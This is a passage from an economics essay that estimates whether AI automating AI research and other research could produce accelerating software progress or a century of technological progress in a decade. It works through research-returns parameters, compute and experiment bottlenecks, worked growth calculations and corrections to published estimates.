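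Anthropic's researchers describe these as scenarios rather than forecasts, and the data behind them have clear limits. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) reports that the study classified 207,049 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026, using a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks, and surveyed 528 researchers. A language model did the classifying, and in a test on 5,000 artificial conversations it chose the right task 69 percent of the time. A language model also rated how well AI could do each task, so the size of the gains depends partly on AI's assessment of its own abilities. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

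Records of how researchers use AI fit the idea of bottlenecks better than any particular number. Gathering data takes 29 percent of research time but accounts for only about 12 percent of sessions with Claude. Writing takes 16 percent of the time and accounts for 32 percent of sessions in the general version of Claude. Researchers also rarely used Claude to generate ideas, although in the survey they ranked ideas and data gathering as the most important parts of their work.

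Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar concentration among 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. After about a third of their requests, the scientists clarified, checked or revised the AI's output, and did so more often when the work required more expertise.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of more than 600 scientists. It reports that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI and spend most of that time on more research. In a 40-hour week, seven hours would be a gain of about 21 percent in time for other work, far less than a doubling. Scientists also report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and more AI output to check.

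AI may learn to do much of the checking, as it already does in mathematics with proof-checking programs. Clearing the backlog of hypotheses is harder because many tests need equipment, materials and time as well as a researcher.

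## Allowing for computing power and experiments

Even if AI supplies almost unlimited thinking, researchers still have to test their ideas. In AI research, most tests run on the same chips as the AI systems doing the research. But some forecasters think AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without any additional chips.

### The threshold for the software-only loop

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of research AI can do per chip, and let K be the stock of chips. Once AI does all the research, research effort equals A × K. Putting this into the idea production function gives:

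growth rate of A = θ × (A × K)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × K^λ × A^(λ−β)

If K is fixed, the growth rate rises with A only when λ is greater than β, that is, when r > 1. A larger stock of chips makes progress faster throughout but doesn't change whether it accelerates. The condition for the whole economy, r + d > 1, is easier to meet because reinvestment adds d.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one of them. Two papers double software efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50 percent more papers than the last,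 the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

The table shows the results of the same reasoning for other values of r, assuming that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a month. That is close to the pace Forethought expects soon after AI takes over AI research.

| r for software | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
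|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 3 doublings in the first year |
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 5 doublings in the first year |
| 1 | the same | 12 doublings in the first year |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | infinite after about 9 months |
| 3 | 37 percent shorter | infinite after less than 3 months |

Infinite efficiency is impossible, so the last two rows show only how soon the model would stop being useful. Progress could also be fast without accelerating. If r were 0.7, software would become 32 times as efficient in about ten months, an increase Forethought compares to the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

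### Forethought's estimate

To estimate r, Forethought compares how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. It relies most on Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median improvement on large problems across many types of algorithm was 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7 percent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though Forethought warns that this figure is especially uncertain.

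They then adjust for gains that these studies miss, and settle on a range of about 1 to 4 for r. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and this might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities, and not only old ones achieved with less computing power, might double it again.

But all this progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and each increase in hardware scale may have made some new discoveries easy. To account for computing power staying fixed, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. It concludes that a software-only acceleration is "at least decently likely" if AI can do all AI research and people do not intervene.

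That range includes both slowing and accelerating progress, and it depends on rough judgements about how to adjust the starting figures. The starting figures may also be too high. Those for computer vision and for algorithms in general are close to simple ratios of growth rates, and a ratio of this kind overstated r in the chess engine study. Forethought makes a good case that r could exceed 1 with fixed chips, but a weaker case that it probably does.

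### Retraining time

Developers must also train each new generation of models, which can take months. Forethought expects this to delay acceleration rather than prevent it, because better algorithms can shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of ten to build a more powerful model and the remaining factor of three to cut a two-month training run to 20 days. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

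In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord studies this delay more closely. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but each AI system has to exist before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time needed to build each system the generation time. Suppose the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number fit into any finite period, so progress cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each generation.

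Progress could still be very fast with a minimum generation time. If the minimum were three months and each generation tripled efficiency, software could improve 81-fold a year, compared with about fourfold at the pace Forethought estimates for early 2025. Progress could keep accelerating if each generation brought a larger gain than the last. Ord thinks it more likely that growth would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a fast but steady rate once that time reaches its minimum, and then slow as software approaches its limits.

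### Experiments as a second input

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and other work, and only 10 percent for final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but the number of chips for experiments stayed the same, most of the researchers' ideas might go untested.

Besiroglu and Erdil made this argument to Patel in April 2025. Besiroglu pointed out that ordinary software has improved about 30 percent a year, close to the pace of computer hardware. AI software improved at a similar rate until developers began greatly increasing their computing power, then sped up. Most major advances have come from companies with many chips rather than from universities. Several of these advances made better use of chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models,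 lets chips process text in parallel.

Patel objected that hardware and software could improve together without one causing the other. He added that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind despite having far less computing power. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck, so a company with better ideas can beat one that wastes its chips. This explains the OpenAI example but doesn't address the objection about causation. Growing computing power could have caused the software gains, but companies could also have bought more chips because they expected better software.

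In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show how the dispute affects the threshold by modeling research effort as a combination of researchers and experimental computing power, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them. They assume that the number of chips is fixed and that better software lets those chips run more AI researchers but not more experiments.

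| Elasticity σ | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (1 − w) > 1, where w is the weight of computing power in research |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

If σ is 1 and computing power has half the weight, r must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find, in which case a fixed team of humans could keep accelerating progress without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

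But a σ slightly below 1 could allow a long acceleration before experiments became the limit. If researchers and computing power start with equal weight, then under their formula unlimited AI researchers would raise research effort only twofold when σ is 0.5 and fivefold when it is 0.7, but 512-fold when it is 0.9. Erdil raised the same issue with Patel, asking how far software could improve before the fixed stock of chips held it back.

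### Cheaper experiments and smaller budgets

Patel suggested that research needs experiments rather than computing power itself, and that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Besiroglu thought that running a model with the abilities of the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper in about two years. If the computing power needed for a useful experiment falls as fast as that needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can support more of both, and the threshold returns to r > 1.

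Whitfill and Wu answer this in a footnote. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, better algorithms don't change how many useful experiments a company can run. They make each experiment more efficient, but they also make the best model more powerful, so the next experiment must match a higher standard. The number of experiments depends on how the company divides its chips between research and training.

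The disagreement is therefore about how large experiments need to be. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Such predictions make each chip more useful, but in Whitfill and Wu's model they sustain acceleration only if AI researchers keep getting better at making them. Forethought also expects AI researchers to find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and put more work into methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions for existing models. These savings are plausible, but nobody knows how long they could continue.

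AI researchers' own estimates suggest that computing power matters less than Besiroglu and Erdil think. Patel described a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in which researchers said they would still make about a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. Patel gave different figures a moment later, so the numbers are only approximate.

Even taken at face value, this answer is compatible with very different futures. Ignoring duplication, if σ is 1, the answer implies a weight of about 0.32 for computing power, and r would have to exceed about 1.5. If σ is 0.5, it implies a weight of only 0.07, and even unlimited AI researchers could raise research effort at most about 15-fold. Asking researchers about a smaller computing budget therefore does not show what would happen if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold.

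Erdil also pointed out that one researcher with fewer chips could still learn from colleagues and rivals who had more, but not if the whole industry were short of chips. Besiroglu distrusts such accounts in general because researchers often credit an elegant idea for advances that depended on computing power.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Some researchers thought companies could overcome this limit by building more computing capacity, while others thought it might prevent explosive growth. The concern is common, but the interviews cannot be used to estimate σ.

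### Estimates of the trade-off

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. The more easily a company can replace researchers with computing power, the more it should shift its spending toward chips when they become cheaper.

Their main model gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power can easily substitute for each other. A second model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the best current model. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The conclusion about whether a software-only loop can accelerate therefore depends on the choice of model.

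Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the second model because it determines the number of large experiments each company could run. The first model is sensitive to how they calculate the price of computing power. With a different calculation, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the threshold, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

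Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called this evidence inconclusive in September 2026. They add that AI may help most with software that takes little computing power to test, such as the code for running models, and least with new model designs, which need large experiments. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a developer's computing power. Even if AI cut one process's use to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stall until AI also improved the parts that are hard to test.

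*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead models AI that can do only some research tasks. In this model, acceleration lasts only if the cost of running AI falls fast enough to increase the supply of AI researchers, and AI learns the remaining human tasks fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck. Faster progress on one cannot make up for falling short on the other.

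For running costs, Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. For new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. After removing the part of this growth due to more computing power, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations that vary the inputs, though Tadepalli does not treat this figure as a probability. In most of the other simulations, running costs fall too slowly for their returns to exceed 1.

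The model leaves out computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges, and including it makes acceleration less likely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a stock of chips that grows about 3.3-fold a year. If computing power for experiments grew at that rate and mattered as much as staff, returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.9. With a fixed stock of chips, the 0.9 figure applies if the computing power needed for an experiment falls as fast as the computing power needed to run an AI researcher. If experiments keep needing the same computing power and σ is 1, the figure falls to about 0.45.

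Another result that Tadepalli reports supports Besiroglu's side more directly. Researchers retrained older AI designs with and without individual innovations to estimate the sources of efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9 percent a year, was independent of scale. AI that already runs at large scale would keep its past gains, but with a fixed stock of chips it could not scale up further to get new ones. If only the scale-independent gains could continue, r would be about 0.1. The 9 percent figure is the lowest from Tadepalli's four sources on efficiency, and the highest is above threefold a year, so it is a warning rather than a central estimate.

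Better evidence would have to come from experiments on research itself. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for such experiments in a 2025 Epoch AI essay that Tadepalli cites. Besiroglu told Patel that some companies already give their training teams different numbers of people and chips, and urged the companies to publish the results. He doubted that even these results would settle the question, because companies rarely let the balance between people and chips get far out of line. A more informative test would give similar teams very unequal amounts of computing power and measure how far extra AI labour made up for the difference.

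On present evidence, software alone is somewhat less likely than not to produce lasting acceleration, because allowing for experiments mostly lowers estimates of r that were already close to 1. In practice companies would keep adding chips, which makes acceleration more likely than it would be with a fixed number of chips, as in these models.

### Experiments in the physical world

In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy pointed out that research alternates between thinking and testing, and that many tests involve waiting for a disease to progress, a crop to grow or engineers to build a rocket. A faster algorithm can shorten an AI experiment but not a crop's growing season. Suppose thinking takes 40 percent of a project's time and testing takes 60 percent. Instant thinking would make the project only 1.7 times as fast. If researchers could also cut testing time by two thirds, it would be five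 times as fast.

Besiroglu thinks such cuts are likely. He asks Clancy to imagine a thousand times as much thinking going into research, and they discuss three ways this could save time in work on drugs, rockets and fusion reactors. Researchers could run many tests at once, design each test to reveal more, and replace some tests with simulations.

Running tests in parallel can save a lot of time. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,024 possible doses, and each test takes a year. If they run one test at a time and always choose the middle of the remaining range, they need ten tests, which take ten years. With 31 tests at once, they can narrow the range to 32 doses in the first year and find the answer with another 31 tests in the second. With 1,023 tests at once, they need only one year.

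Besiroglu is therefore right that parallel tests can replace a sequence, and he accepts that this would be wasteful. The number of tests rises from 10 to 62 and then to 1,023. That may be practical for plant varieties but much less so for fusion reactors or for trials that need thousands of patients. Some sequences are also harder to replace, because nobody can design the second test until the first has revealed an unexpected problem. Each test also takes a year, so running more of them in parallel cannot produce an answer sooner than that.

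Better design and simulation would reduce the number of tests. If AI could use earlier results to rule out all but 32 of the doses in advance, the slow method would take five years instead of ten, and the one-year method would need 31 tests instead of 1,023. Besiroglu expects simulation to work well for cars, rockets and computer chips, where engineers know most of the relevant physics. For drugs, he suggests AI could learn from all earlier trials and predict which compounds are toxic. This is less certain, because past trials may be a poor guide to a new kind of drug, and researchers would still need to check the predictions in real patients.

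Clancy called these answers "pretty speculative", and neither man offered data on how many tests AI could replace or how much faster the rest could become. His objection is strongest against claims of large savings in medicine and agriculture. It is weaker against the claim that more thinking saves some testing time, since running tests in parallel requires money but no scientific breakthrough. The Anthropic estimates put the gains in chemistry and biology at three- or fourfold for AI that does all the non-physical work. They are a reasonable guide to what abundant thinking could achieve in those fields if laboratory work stayed as slow as it is now.

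Ord's point about generation time applies here too. He notes that some improvements to an AI system's tools take seconds to test, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to develop. A plant breeder who can grow two generations of a crop each year gets 20 generations in a decade, however many AI researchers help. The AI researchers might triple the gain from each generation by choosing better parent plants, but progress would keep accelerating only if each generation's gain were larger than the one before.

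## Calculating ten years of progress after parity

The idea production function can convert an assumption about research effort into an amount of progress, which is easier to judge. The calculation below is an illustration, not a published forecast. It assumes that r is 0.3 and that technology grew 1 percent a year before parity, Jones's rough average for the United States over the past half century. On the steady path, these values imply that research effort grew about 3.3 percent a year before parity. The calculation fixes the path of effort in advance, so extra output does not fund extra research.

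### Integrating the equation

Erdil and colleagues give the general solution. The idea production function says that the growth rate of A equals θ × R^λ × A^(−β). Multiplying both sides by A^β and applying the chain rule gives:

yearly increase in A^β = β × θ × R^λ

A^β therefore works as a running total of research, and adding up the research done since parity gives the new level of technology.

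Set A to 1 at parity. Technology was growing 1 percent a year just before, so θ × R^λ was 0.01. Suppose research effort then jumps by a factor m and afterwards keeps its old growth. After t years:

A^β = 1 + m^λ × (e^(0.01βt) − 1)

Suppose the jump is tenfold and λ is 1, which makes β 3.33. After ten years, e^(0.333) is 1.396, so the bracket is 0.396 and A^β is 1 + 10 × 0.396 = 4.96. Raising 4.96 to the power 0.3 gives an A of 1.62. At the old rate, technology would have taken 48 years to rise that much (the natural logarithm of 1.62, divided by 0.01). With no jump, m is 1 and the formula gives ten years of progress in ten years, as it should.

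If effort instead grows fivefold every year, the sum is different:

A^β = 1 + 0.01β × (5^(λt) − 1) / (λ × ln 5)

If λ is 1, A^β reaches about 202,000 after ten years. Technology is then 39 times its starting level, which is 367 years of progress at the old rate.

### Results for four paths

The table shows how many years of progress at the old rate each path produces in ten years. In the jumps, research effort stops at ten or a hundred times its old level because AI cannot do some tasks. Fivefold yearly growth is MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case. All columns keep r at 0.3.

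| Research effort after parity | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old growth | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Jumps tenfold, then keeps its old growth | 48 | 38 | 27 | 16 |
| Jumps a hundredfold, then keeps its old growth | 111 | 92 | 62 | 24 |
| Grows fivefold every year | 367 | 328 | 251 | 61 |

Even without duplication (λ = 1), ten times the research effort never produces ten times the progress over the decade, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After a tenfold jump in effort, technology at first grows 10 percent a year. The rate falls to 7.7 percent after one year, 4.2 percent after five, and below 3 percent after nine. By the tenth year, technology is 62 percent above its starting level, and a given amount of research effort adds only a fifth as much growth as it did at parity.

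A formula from Jones implies that growth takes 2.9 years to fall halfway back to its steady rate after the tenfold jump. After a hundredfold jump, technology initially grows 100 percent a year, but its growth rate falls halfway back in less than four months.

In the long run, an m-fold jump multiplies technology by m^r relative to its old path. With r = 0.3, a tenfold jump eventually doubles technology, since 10^0.3 is about 2. That is a permanent lead of 69 years, 38 of which are gained in the first decade. A hundredfold jump eventually quadruples technology, for a lead of 138 years, 101 of which are gained in the first decade.

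Jones applies the same rule to human researchers. With returns of one third, income per person would eventually be 44 percent higher if economic development in China, India and other countries tripled the number of researchers in the world, and 91 percent higher if the number increased sevenfold.

An overnight jump in research effort is unrealistic, but a short ramp-up reduces the total only slightly. Suppose effort grew fivefold a year until it reached a hundred times its old level, which would take just under three years, and then returned to its old growth rate. With λ at 1, the decade would bring 102 years of progress instead of 111.

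### How much duplication matters

Because r is the same in every column, a lower λ comes with a lower β, so duplication delays the gain from a jump without changing its eventual size. With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold jump starts technology growing 10 percent a year, compared with 100 percent when λ is 1. In the first decade, technology gains only 52 years of its eventual 138-year lead.

The lowest value in the table comes from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a review of published estimates that found an average of about 0.2 and some evidence of publication bias. That average is probably too low for this calculation, which measures research by labour, because studies that did the same tended to produce higher estimates. But studies of rich countries alone tended to produce lower ones, so heavy duplication is a real possibility.

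At that value of λ, even research effort that grows fivefold every year produces only 61 years of progress. λ would have to be above about 0.26 for the same growth to produce a century of progress. A low r reduces progress less in this case. With r at 0.1 and λ at 1, fivefold growth would still produce 133 years of progress.

These estimates describe human researchers, so the right column for AI is uncertain.

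### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in the ten years after parity. To illustrate the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in one decade. In that timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and people walk on the moon less than four years later.

A tenfold jump in research effort falls well short of producing a century of progress in ten years. That would take a jump of about 68-fold with λ at 1, 134-fold at 0.75 and 560-fold at 0.5. If effort instead grows fivefold each year, progress passes 100 years after about four and a half years with λ at 1, although the first year brings only 2.4 years of progress. The claim therefore depends mainly on whether research effort can keep growing for several years or soon reaches a limit.

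MacAskill and Moorhouse use slightly different values, with λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and technology growing 1.25 percent a year before parity. They report that fivefold yearly growth in effort would raise technology about 50-fold in ten years, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress. Integrating their equation gives only a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years of progress. They probably calculated in yearly steps, which gives a 49-fold rise if effort grows fivefold before the first step.

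They also estimate that achieving a century of progress in a decade requires effort to roughly double every year. Integrating over the decade, however, shows that doubling gives 81 years of progress, and that a full century requires effort to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Neither correction changes their conclusion, because effort grows much faster than that in their conservative case.

The starting point matters more. The table's figure of 367 years is based on total research effort growing fivefold a year from the first day. If AI instead begins with 1 percent as much research effort as humans, and only the AI part grows fivefold a year, the figure falls to 228 years.

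Including physical inputs lowers the result by a similar amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version in which thinking has a weight of 0.7 in research, and physical labour and equipment have a weight of 0.3. If thinking grew fivefold a year and the physical inputs did not grow, the illustration would give 232 years of progress. This version sets the elasticity of substitution to 1, so more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. With a lower elasticity, research effort would reach a ceiling, and the rows with jumps would be a better guide.

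A different equation could change the answer even more. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try one in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold rise in effort adds the same number of percentage points to growth. Assuming ideas do not get harder to find, a 10 million-fold rise in effort would raise technology growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. They concede that under this equation the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas do get harder to find.

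Growth would also reach 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade. If effort grew at a steady rate, growth would average about 10.6 percent, and the decade would bring only about 70 years of progress. Past data cannot show which equation would hold after such a large rise in effort.

A century of progress in a decade is plausible if AI research effort keeps multiplying for several years and duplication is moderate, but unlikely if experiments or human tasks limit total effort to about ten times its old level.

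### Common calculation errors

The table shows how far several common errors change the ten-year results. The figures are years of progress at the old rate.

| Error | Wrong result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that growth stays at 10 percent a year after a tenfold jump | 100 | 48 |
| Using the long-run growth rate from the first day when effort grows fivefold a year | 483 | 367 |
| Counting better algorithms twice when effort grows fivefold a year | 628 | 367 |
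| Ignoring duplication after a hundredfold jump when λ is 0.5 | 111 | 62 |
| Lowering λ to 0.5 after a hundredfold jump but leaving β at 3.33 | 48 | 62 |

The first error mistakes a level effect for a growth effect. The error is easy to spot in forecasts that extend past ten years, because they show the same gain every decade. In the correct calculation, a tenfold jump brings 48 years of progress in the first decade, 22 in the second and 17 in the third. Tadepalli argues similarly that in research on AI itself, a fixed population of AI researchers cannot sustain exponential growth. Lower running costs act like population growth because they let the same chips run more researchers.

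Multiplying r by the growth rate of effort gives technology's growth rate only on the steady path. When effort begins to grow fivefold a year, technology takes several years to approach its new growth rate of 48 percent. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect this shortcut to hold if self-improving AI pushes progress off that path.

Double counting is harder to notice. The fivefold figure already combines a twofold yearly increase in computing power with a 2.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Multiplying by the efficiency gain again gives 12.5-fold growth. A quick check is to compare the growth of AI research effort with the product of the growth in computing power and the growth in efficiency. If effort grows faster, something else must account for the difference, such as smarter models.

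Adding up the growth rates of different inputs is a similar mistake. Cunningham and colleagues instead average them, weighted by spending. If staff grows at 20 percent a year and computing power at 100 percent, and each takes half the budget, research effort grows at 60 percent a year, not 120.

A calculation that ignores duplication overstates progress because it treats a hundred researchers working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a hundred years. Correcting λ alone understates progress, because it also cuts r from 0.3 to 0.15. The historical data constrain r better than they constrain λ or β, so a forecaster who changes λ should usually change β too.

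The last error is to extrapolate the equation until technology becomes infinite. This does not happen on any of the four paths, because their research effort does not depend on technology. It can happen on a particular date in models where better technology produces more research effort, but Jones notes that this requires ideas of unlimited productivity. If there is a best possible idea, technology stops improving once researchers find it.

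Even finite results can become absurd if the calculation runs too long. Jones notes that bacteria doubling every twenty minutes would match the Earth's mass within two days if nothing stopped them. Research effort that grew fivefold a year for twenty years would rise 95 trillion-fold. Starting from today's roughly 10 million human researchers, that would be equivalent to almost a billion trillion people.

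Forecasters can avoid this by stopping the calculation when an input passes a stated limit. That may happen early, because even MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case requires about 1,000 times as much computing power for running AI, and algorithms about 10,000 times as efficient, within ten years.

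## Adding the feedback from output to research

The ten-year calculations leave out the additional chips that could be bought with the higher output from better technology. Those chips can run more AI workers and researchers, whose work raises output again.

### The acceleration condition

The test that Erdil and Besiroglu use, in which growth accelerates if r + d is greater than 1, comes from a short equation:

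Y = A × K^d

Y is output, and K is the combined stock of accumulable inputs, such as machines and the chips that run AI workers.

K grows through investment. If the economy invests a share s of its output and nothing wears out, then:

growth rate of K = s × Y / K

So the growth of the stock speeds up only if output grows faster than the stock does. Suppose K grows at a rate g, and research effort grows at the same rate because the same chips run the AI researchers. On the steady path, technology then grows at r × g. Output grows by that amount plus the d × g that comes from having more inputs:

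growth rate of Y = (r + d) × g

If r + d is greater than 1, output grows faster than the stock, so investment rises relative to the stock and g rises. If r + d is less than 1, g falls.

The table applies this to three economies, with r set to 0.3. The third column assumes that all other inputs stay fixed, and the last assumes that they grow 1 percent a year.

| What the economy can accumulate | r + d | Growth when other inputs are fixed | Steady growth when other inputs grow 1 percent a year |
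|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only, with a weight of 0.35 | 0.65 | halves each time the stock rises 7-fold | 1.9 percent |
| Everything except inputs with a weight of 0.35 | 0.95 | halves each time the stock rises a million-fold | 7 percent |
| Nearly everything, with a weight of 0.9 | 1.2 | doubles each time the stock rises 32-fold | none, because growth accelerates |

Growth slows in the first case, even though the case assumes that research effort grows as fast as the stock of machines. That assumption is optimistic for today's economy, where people still do most research.

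The second economy falls just short of the threshold, but its growth slows too gradually for people in it to notice. If fixed inputs had a weight of 35 percent, growth would therefore not accelerate, but it could still be fast.

Growth accelerates in the third economy, though perhaps not quickly. If the stock initially grew 10 percent a year and the investment rate stayed the same, its growth rate would take 25 years to reach 20 percent. Starting from 30 percent, the growth rate would take about eight years to reach 60 percent. The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but the starting rate depends on how much the economy invests and what an AI worker costs.

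### When the weights change

This form of the condition assumes that every input keeps the same weight however abundant the others become, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution σ is 1. When σ is below 1, scarce inputs gain weight as the rest of the economy grows, so d falls.

An economy can pass the test when AI reaches parity and fail it a few years later. Suppose the fixed inputs in the third economy start with a weight of 0.1 and σ is 0.5. By the time the accumulable inputs have quadrupled, the weight of the fixed inputs has risen to 0.31, r + d has fallen just below 1, and the acceleration has ended. If σ is 0.9, the acceleration lasts until the accumulable inputs have grown about 190,000-fold.

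The value of r could change too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard growth models, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without limit. The paper calls this implausible because people can divide a research problem into only so many useful parts. It still predicts that automated research will bring a technological explosion. If research did reach a maximum pace, adding researchers would not speed it up, and the loop would depend on d alone. With d below 1, growth could at best hold steady in the long run.

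### Why software alone faces a harder test

With a fixed stock of chips, r for software must exceed 1, because software has to produce all the extra research effort. The whole economy can also build more chips and machines, so r only has to exceed 1 − d. If d is 0.9, r only has to exceed 0.1, which is well below the central estimate for the American economy.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* makes a similar comparison for AI progress. It puts the chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with about 65 percent for better chip technology alone and about 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, but their order makes sense because a second chip factory can make as many chips as the first without any new ideas, while each software improvement leaves fewer easy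 ones to find.

The feedback from output to research makes the test easier to pass, but it also takes longer to have an effect. A company can put a better algorithm into use within days, but a chip factory takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues focus on software partly because they expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower.

### What a chip could earn

In later interviews, Besiroglu uses the price of AI chips to argue that the loop could be fast. A leading chip costs about $30,000, and he assumes it matches the computing power of a human brain. If it could replace a worker who earns $50,000 to $100,000 a year, it would earn back its price in four to seven months. He concludes that the stock of AI workers could double in about a year.

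That leaves a reasonable margin for other costs. Suppose electricity costs $10,000 a year per chip, a third of the chips wear out each year, and owners reinvest half of what the chips earn after paying for electricity. The stock of chips would then double in about seven months at the higher wage and two years at the lower one.

The estimate of the brain's computing speed matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, or 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second. That is more than their central estimate for the brain but only about a sixth of the higher one. If it took six chips to replace one person, the chips would cost $180,000, plus $60,000 a year for electricity. They would lose money if the person earned $50,000 a year. If the person earned $100,000, the chips would take four and a half years to pay for themselves, longer than their assumed life of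 three years.

The estimate also equates computing power with ability. It assumes that AI software uses a chip as effectively as a person uses a brain, which is close to assuming that AI can match people at every job. Many jobs would need a robot as well as a chip. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, more than three times the price of the chip.

Wages and chip prices would also change. If labour has a weight of 0.7 in production and the number of machines stays fixed, a tenfold rise in the number of workers halves the wage. Building more machines could prevent this, but would leave less money for chips. A rush to buy chips would also raise their price until manufacturers could expand. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that their calculation ignores this price rise.

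Other omissions make the estimate too cautious. A chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year, about four times as many as a full-time employee works. Developers can spread the cost of training one model over millions of copies, and hardware keeps getting cheaper.

The $15,000 per AI worker in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth formula is based on the same chip, and it seems to be a mistake. They allow $30,000 for the chip and another $30,000 for three years of electricity. Since the chip does the work of 1.6 people, this comes to $12,500 per worker per year, which is close to their figure. But the formula should use the full price of adding a worker, which is $37,500. An economy that invested 20 percent of its output would then grow 16 percent a year instead of 30. If the electricity is paid for out of later income, the price is about $19,000 and growth is 26 percent.

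Besiroglu's doubling time of about a year is possible only if AI software is about as efficient as the brain and manufacturers can meet the demand.

### How fast chip capacity is growing

The world's stock of AI computing power is already growing faster than that. Cunningham and colleagues use a mid-2026 Epoch AI estimate that it grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

This pace shows that manufacturers can expand quickly, but not that the loop is working. AI companies pay for most of their chips with investors' money, not with what AI has earned. They have also taken manufacturing capacity from other products. In April 2025, Patel put AI chips at about 5 percent of the most advanced chip production, and Erdil noted that much of the rest went into phones. AI chip production could therefore have risen up to 20-fold without new factories. After that, it can grow only as fast as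 companies can build factories and the economy can pay for them.

### Research that depends more on equipment

Before the interviews, Besiroglu had studied a weaker form of the loop, in which people still do the research but rely more on computers. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected data on 151 AI models for classifying images or finding objects in them. They estimated how much of each model's performance came from computing power and how much from the skill of its developers, which they inferred from publication records.

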